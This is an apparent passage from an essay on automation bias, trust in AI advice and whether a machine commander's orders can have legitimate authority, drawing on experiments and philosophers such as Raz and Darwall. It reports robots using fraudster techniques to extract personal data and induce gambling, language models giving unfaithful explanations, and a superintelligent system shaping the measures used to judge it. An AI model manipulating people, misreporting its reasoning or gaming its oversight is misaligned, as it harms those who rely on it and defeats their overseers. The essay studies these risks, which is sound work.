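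When the AI was right, the groups performed about equally well. When it was wrong, people in the cognitive forcing groups accepted its answer significantly less often, so cognitive forcing improved calibration. Yet participants preferred and trusted the easier interfaces, even though they performed worse with them. An employer who chose the interface workers liked best might therefore let more mistakes through.

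Deciding before seeing the machine's answer should help because a wrong answer can strongly influence even experts. In one reviewed experiment, 27 radiologists judged mammograms using AI scores. When the score was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from about 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people were more likely to agree with an AI's wrong suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view.

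Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has drawbacks, though. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who made their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it when the AI disagreed. When the AI agreed, they could come to trust it too much in later cases. Showing the AI's answer first made diagnoses more accurate overall, but gave wrong advice more influence. If a machine is very reliable, showing its answer first could therefore be better on average, even if its rare mistakes become more dangerous.

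Deciding first also takes time, which people under command may not have. A machine could have a patrol leader mark her preferred route before it showed its own, but not in the middle of an ambush. In the review's experiments, people followed an AI's suggestion more when they had less time to decide, and relied more on their own judgement when they had longer to study the problem before seeing the suggestion. A pilot who stopped to work out her own answer before following a TCAS order could cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

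A designer also needs to know why people accept wrong answers. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without looking at readily available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The people who left the smoke-filled building without noticing the exit sign are close to the weak form. The cook who checked the recipe and still put the mushroom in the pot shows the strong form. An interface that makes people check could help those who overlooked the sign, but the cook had already checked and needed a reason to believe she was allowed to act on what she found.

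In an experiment with software for selecting job applicants, Kupfer and colleagues found that people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling people that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing that they were responsible for the outcome had no significant effect. Armies often point out that officers remain responsible for the targets they approve. If this finding carries over to targeting, reminding officers of that responsibility will do less to make them examine the evidence than telling them how the software tends to fail.

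Even a careful operator may not notice what the machine has left out. Matzen and colleagues found that people had more difficulty noticing when an AI had overlooked a target than when it had raised a false alarm. A missed target gives the operator no alarm to examine. An interface could prompt her to search a few areas that the machine had marked as clear, though this would leave less time for checking alarms.

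### Adjusting the interface to the person

The same interface will not suit everyone, because a design that stops one person from accepting too much may lead another to reject good advice. Israelsen and Ahmed call cues "tutoring" if they change with the user's characteristics and experience, and "telling" if they are the same for everyone. To tutor, a machine needs a way to estimate how each user is likely to respond.

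A person's first few choices may predict whether they will follow a machine's recommendations better than a questionnaire does. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, analysed three experiments in which people went from building to building with a robot that made recommendations. Participants first filled in a 12-item questionnaire on their general readiness to trust. In two of the experiments, their answers did not predict how often they followed the robot's recommendations. In the third, people who scored a point higher followed them about 5 percentage points less often, the opposite of what the questionnaire's designers would expect.

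Whether a person followed the robot's first recommendation predicted later compliance. In the third experiment, people who followed it complied nearly 12 points more often for the rest of the task than people who didn't. The predictions were generally poor in one of the other experiments, so a single choice is not enough to classify anyone with confidence.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that a machine could give a fuller explanation to people who seem reluctant to comply. This may help them if they are rejecting good advice. But if only reluctant people get extra explanations, compliance will rise even when they are right to be reluctant, and people who accept everything will get no help. To help people judge when to comply, the machine would also have to slow down those who comply most readily. An employer who measures success by the number of instructions carried out has little reason to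 build such a machine.

### When the machine can talk back

A supervisor built on a language model can combine many of these features, because it can use a human voice, explain itself and accept changes. It can also answer objections fluently. When people in the ten-country experiments judged how human-like an AI was, they paid more attention to how well the conversation flowed and whether the AI seemed to understand their point of view than to whether it might be conscious. A language model can do well on both and still be wrong about the facts behind an order, such as which road is open.

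The effect of conversation on obedience is less clear. Conversation added little in the drone experiments, but it was short and scripted, and the robot could not respond to a participant's reasons. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), a meta-analysis of text chatbots, notes that companies often use such cues to increase acceptance, although it is still unclear whether and when this works in general.

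Just knowing that advice comes from an AI may lead people to defer to it, even without a conversation. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which participants decided whether to cooperate with another player in a financial game. They could see the other player's earlier decisions and received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. They relied more on the AI's advice than on the human expert's, even when it contradicted what they could see.

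Trust in one AI system can also carry over to others. Duan and colleagues found that people tend to apply what they have learned about one AI system to the next, but rarely assume that one person is reliable because another was. A worker who gets good answers from a chatbot at home might therefore trust her employer's AI supervisor too much from the first day, even though it may run on different software and be designed for different aims.

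Aroyo and colleagues distinguish epistemic trust, which concerns the quality of a robot's information, from pragmatic trust, which concerns its physical abilities. A driver can see a robot drop a crate, but if an AI supervisor tells her that every other driver has accepted the new schedule, she may have no way to check. Her trust in what it tells her could therefore remain high long after it has stopped being justified.

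A robot can also use conversation to get people to act against their own interests. In an experiment by Aroyo and others, a robot using techniques borrowed from human fraudsters obtained sensitive personal information from participants and got them to follow its suggestions and gamble money. In a later experiment, a very human-like robot in a position of authority got people to obey morally controversial requests that broke rules set beforehand. These were laboratory sessions with modest stakes, but they show that people sometimes comply with a machine's requests even when they have good reason to refuse.

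The most important part of a conversation with a machine leader may be what happens after someone objects. A driver who says the north road looks dangerous could give the program information it lacks, and a good interface would let her change the order. But the program could also persuade her to drop a correct objection with a plausible reply. If that reply works like the explanations in the medical experiments, it will make her more confident in the order without improving it. A designer could reduce this risk by having the program ask for her route and reasons before it gives its own, and by letting a human dispatcher settle any remaining disagreement.

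## Whether a machine's order can have authority

People sometimes obey orders that they have no duty to obey. If a gunman tells the truck driver to turn south, she may well do it, but she does nothing wrong if she escapes at the next fork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) separates two meanings of the word. A state is a de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has a right to rule. It has authority in the full sense only if it really has that right. Polls and obedience experiments can show whether a machine leader could be a de facto authority. They can inform but not settle whether people would have a duty to obey it, because that is a question about reasons.

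The encyclopedia also separates theoretical from practical authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, while a commander's order is supposed to give a soldier a reason to act. A navigation app has at most theoretical authority, because it only gives the driver a reason to believe that the north road is open. An army that puts a machine in command wants the machine's orders to bind soldiers even when they would have chosen differently.

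### Trusting a machine and relying on it

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust is more than reliance, because only trust can be betrayed. For example, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by it. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits. To trust him in Baier's sense, they would have had to rely on his goodwill towards them.

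If Baier is right, it is hard to see how anyone could trust a machine that has no goodwill. The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people cannot trust AI, because it has no feelings towards them and cannot be responsible for what it does. In his view, people who say they trust AI are either relying on it or trusting the people behind it. Most experimenters define trust more broadly, so that it can rest on good engineering as well as on goodwill. By Baier's definition, much of what surveys record as trust in AI would therefore be reliance.

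Wood draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether somebody is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. One targeting system might hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians beside them, while another might strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back near civilians. The second system deserves less performance trust but, in Wood's view, may deserve more moral trust. Baier could reply that any goodwill here belongs to the designers. Even if that is right, a soldier choosing which system to serve under would want to know about more than its accuracy.

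### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He answered that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. This view, called the service conception, is the most influential modern account of authority, and it does not obviously require goodwill.

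*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out Raz's three main conditions for legitimate authority. Under the normal justification condition, a person must act better on her own reasons if she tries to follow the authority's orders than if she doesn't. Under the dependence condition, the authority must weigh those same reasons when deciding what to order. The independence condition excludes matters where deciding for herself is more important than deciding well.

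Raz held that when an authority meets these conditions, its order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons and is not just another reason to weigh. The truck driver's dry forks show why. If she always follows the machine, she takes 90 correct roads out of 100. If she reconsiders every order and overrules the machine at half of the 34 forks where they disagree, picking those forks no better than at random, she takes only 80. Raz did allow exceptions for clear mistakes, so she could refuse an order to drive into a river.

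On this account, a machine's authority depends on the person and the conditions. In snow, where the machine does no better than chance, it has no authority over her, and even in dry weather it has none over a colleague who finds the open road 95 times out of 100. An army that gave a machine command over every soldier in all conditions would claim more authority than Raz's test could support, although he thought that human governments also claim too much.

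The dependence condition is harder to meet for machines whose owners give them narrow goals. A soldier has duties to her comrades and to civilians, so an order that endangers her can still serve reasons that apply to her. But a supervisor program that considers only costs ignores most of the reasons that apply to a worker, so it would fail the condition however well it cut costs.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law, adds two practical requirements from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its orders, and people must be able to identify what it has ordered without weighing the reasons again. Machines can plainly give orders like "take the north road", which meets the second requirement in a way that "drive responsibly" does not. Nothing so far rules out a machine having authority, provided that it decides better than its subordinates and weighs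 the right reasons.

### Knowing that the machine is better

Raz later added that "to exist authorities must be knowable" to their subjects. Someone who follows a good authority without reliable grounds for believing it good is merely lucky. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement, so it is unclear whether he could consistently keep it. A soldier deciding whether to obey still has to care whether an authority is knowable, because she can act only on what she can find out.

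Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's account requires only that people can assess an authority's record, by comparing the results with what would probably have happened otherwise. They do not need to understand how the machine reasons. Legislators judge central banks this way, by checking whether inflation meets its target.

A machine's record is less informative about rare disasters than about common mistakes. A machine that averaged one disastrous mistake per 100 orders would still have about a 5 percent chance of giving 300 orders without one. A platoon could follow it for months and still have little idea whether it was safe enough.

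Rost is mainly concerned that a superintelligent system with a role in government could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. Rost considers the service conception the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, but thinks it gets harder as the gap in ability between AI and people grows. Today's scheduling software can't shape the measures used to judge it, but the employer using it may be able to, if the employer decides which performance figures workers see.

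### Why being better may not be enough

Even a machine with a perfect record might lack the standing to give orders. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has a right to rule because they know more. Darwall (2011) makes a related objection to Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*. He argues that the fact that a person would act better by treating someone else as an authority is the wrong kind of reason to think that the other person is one.

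For Darwall, authority includes both the right to demand compliance and the other person's accountability for refusing. His example is a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore them, but she cannot demand that he comply, and he does not answer to her if he refuses. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow directives without owing it to whoever issued them. On his view, a machine could create duties even if it cannot hold rights. Darwall's account probably rules this out unless the machine could hold people to account as a member of the moral community.

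Earp and colleagues argue that if authority requires moral responsibility, which AI arguably lacks, an AI that gives orders is like a child who bosses her older siblings about. Her siblings may play along, but they have no obligation to obey her. Earp and colleagues leave open whether authority does require moral responsibility. They add that people may come to feel obliged anyway, as pupils might when a skilful AI teacher tells them to hand in their homework.

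A harder case for Raz involves George, who opposes the Nazis but accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he knows he will run it badly. He slows production more by following their orders incompetently than he could in any other way. He therefore acts better on his own reasons by obeying, yet it seems absurd that the Nazis have authority over him. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses a similar objection, that Raz's test would make a rational and expert dictator legitimate, and finds it stronger than the complaint that Raz set no limits on what an authority may command.

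Nathan Adams proposes a repair that requires an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. A machine can be reliable, and it can easily produce a sentence acknowledging a responsibility, but it is doubtful whether today's systems recognise one in the sense Adams needs.

The best argument that a machine's order can have authority is that the law could confer it. Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light because the law gives the signal its force, even though the light has no authority of its own. International aviation rules do the same for TCAS, the collision-warning system. *The Death of the Legal Author* notes that authority in law always depends on a rule that confers it. A legislature could presumably pass such a rule for a machine commander.

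A traffic light can borrow its authority from people because they decided in advance what red means. A machine commander would make thousands of choices that no legislator or general had considered. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, proposes a rough test of who holds the power in such cases. The people who deploy a system hold the power if they effectively control it, but the system itself may hold power if it learns its own rules and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control. The claim that a machine commander's orders are really the general's becomes less convincing as the machine decides more for itself.

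Another possible objection draws on Raz's independence condition. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it matters more that he choose his own. Someone might similarly argue that a person should never kill on another's judgement. But this would count against human commanders too, so anyone who accepts ordinary armies needs a reason to apply it only to machines.

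### The case for machine command

Supporters of machine command can appeal to Raz's account of authority, since speed, consistency and freedom from fear would all help soldiers act on the reasons they have. For example, if a missile will arrive in 20 seconds, a human commander who needs a minute is too slow to help. Opponents can reply that the same speed leaves subordinates no time to notice a mistake or refuse. The need for speed also justifies handing over only urgent decisions, such as how to defend against the missile, and not a decision made over several days, such as whether to attack a town.

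A consistent machine commander would treat like cases alike, which Lazar counts among the basic standards of the rule of law. A tired officer may send one platoon into danger and spare another for no good reason. But a machine's mistakes are consistent too, so a single fault can affect a whole army. Lazar points out that when the head of a company that sells software for assessing defendants chooses one definition of fairness over another, the choice affects thousands of cases.

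The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because machines do not fear for their own lives or act out of anger. This seems the strongest argument of the three, since frightened and vengeful soldiers do kill civilians. But even under a machine commander, the soldiers and the politicians who set its goals would still feel fear and a desire for revenge. Soldiers also feel pity, which sometimes leads them to spare people they have been ordered to kill. Because a veto can prevent a massacre but cannot start one, Arkin's argument is a stronger case for a machine that can veto strikes than for one that can order them.

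### Who answers for the order

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. The makers and operators of such a machine cannot fully predict or control it, so blaming them for what it does seems unfair, but blaming the machine makes no sense. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied the argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the officer who sent it did not choose its target. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

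Wood replies that the person who releases an unpredictable system is responsible for taking that risk, much as a dog's handler is. This is persuasive for an officer who knows the system and chooses when to use it. It is less helpful for a soldier under a machine commander, because she fires at a target the machine chose, and somebody else chose the machine.

Earp and colleagues cite research by Elish on how human operators can bear a disproportionate share of responsibility for failures, while the companies that supply the systems keep more control than they admit. A law could formally close the gap in responsibility by naming an officer who answers for every order the machine gives, but an officer who could not inspect or stop those orders would be a scapegoat.

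Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and the power to impose sanctions. In human institutions, one part can compensate for another. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but its governor still has to testify to legislators, who can influence the choice of the next governor. Rost argues that with a system far more capable than its overseers, all three would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge the system's performance independently. An army could avoid this for now by limiting machines to tasks its inspectors can check.

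### Dignity and the person who fires

The dignity argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes and a named officer is accountable for what it does. Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human should make the decision to use lethal force and bear the moral weight of each death. A machine can classify a man as a target without understanding what he will lose, so on this view, letting it decide whether to kill him treats him as an object.

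Critics reply that war is already full of undignified deaths. An artillery crew never sees the people it kills, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects his victim. It is hard to explain why the victim would prefer either to an accurate machine, particularly if the machine would kill fewer people. Defenders can answer that hateful killing is also an affront to dignity and that a human being at least decided to fire the artillery. This answer is consistent, but it does not show that dignity outweighs lives. If a machine commander would save 100 civilians in a battle, defenders would still have to justify letting a human decide instead.

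The argument is harder to apply when a machine gives the order, because a human being may still pull the trigger. If the requirement is that a person understands what killing means, the soldier might satisfy it. But if she has to fire as soon as the order arrives, she has little part in the decision. Her presence would meet Heyns's concern only if she could consider the killing and refuse.

### Rule by algorithm

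In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher raised a political objection to "algocracy", meaning government in which algorithms make or heavily constrain decisions. He argued that public decisions are legitimate partly because the people they affect can take part in them and understand the reasons. Algorithms may produce better results through processes that few people can follow, and citizens would then have to choose between better decisions and a say in them. Danaher doubted that resisting such systems, or adapting to them by, for example, reviewing their decisions, would fully succeed.

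How serious this is depends on why people cannot follow the algorithm. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools or disclosure could fix, from incomprehensibility, which would remain even with full access because no human could follow the reasoning. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend, is only opaque, because its maker treats its workings as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they were warned about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. The warnings did not reveal how the program worked, so it remained opaque even though disclosure could have fixed that.

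One objection to Danaher is that armies and companies are not democracies. Soldiers do not vote on orders, and many never learn the reasons for them. But a human general answers to courts and an elected government, and an inquiry can question him afterwards. Lazar's standards allow for this kind of accountability. They require that power serve good ends and that those who hold it have the authority to do so and follow proper procedures, which include explanations, a way to contest decisions and the possibility of dismissal. A machine commander could meet some of these procedural requirements after a battle if it kept a record that investigators could understand. Without such a record, a soldier who had been right to object to an order could have trouble proving that the objection was justified.

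### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers have to contest an unlawful order when they receive it, without waiting for an inquiry. American troops must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, as Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty to* (2025) explains. A soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to torture a prisoner, can be prosecuted and cannot defend herself by saying that a superior gave it. She can also be court-martialed for refusing a lawful order, so she has to judge correctly whether the order is lawful.

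The article reports the first results of a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 818 active-duty troops in June 2025. Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order". Asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians. Yet 69 percent said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city when that question came first. The share was 56 percent among troops who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders.

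If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap of 13 points is too large to be due to chance. Reminding troops that shooting civilians breaks international law also raised their willingness to disobey by 8 points. Soldiers who know the duty in general evidently may not apply it to a particular order, and a short reminder seems to help. These figures are preliminary and concern imaginary orders, which troops could refuse without risking prison. No question about orders from a machine appears in the article, so the figures are only a baseline for orders from humans.

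They are a discouraging baseline, because the order to bomb a city is unusually easy to recognise as wrong. A machine's order might consist of coordinates and a time. The strike is probably lawful if the coordinates belong to an ammunition store, and probably a crime if they belong to a hospital full of patients. A soldier who cannot see what is there cannot recognise the order as manifestly illegal. She still has a duty to refuse the torture order, whether a person or a machine gives it, but that duty gives her almost no guidance on the orders that a targeting machine is most likely to get wrong.

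When a human commander gives an order without reasons, a soldier can often ask what the target is, and the commander knows he may have to repeat his answer in court. A machine built on a language model could also answer, but its explanation might not match the process that produced the order, and it would risk nothing by giving a false one.

An army could move the duty to check orders for lawfulness from soldiers to the officers who approve the machine. This is reasonable when those officers have time to check, but it removes the soldier's check, and the soldier is the last person who might notice that the building is a hospital. Alternatively, the army could require every lethal order to show the target, the evidence and the expected civilian deaths, and give soldiers a right to hold fire when any of these is missing. This would take time, and in some fights the delay would lead to deaths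 on the soldiers' own side. It would at least give soldiers information for judging the order. The army could first test, using human orders, whether prompting soldiers to consider lawfulness when they receive an order changes what they do.
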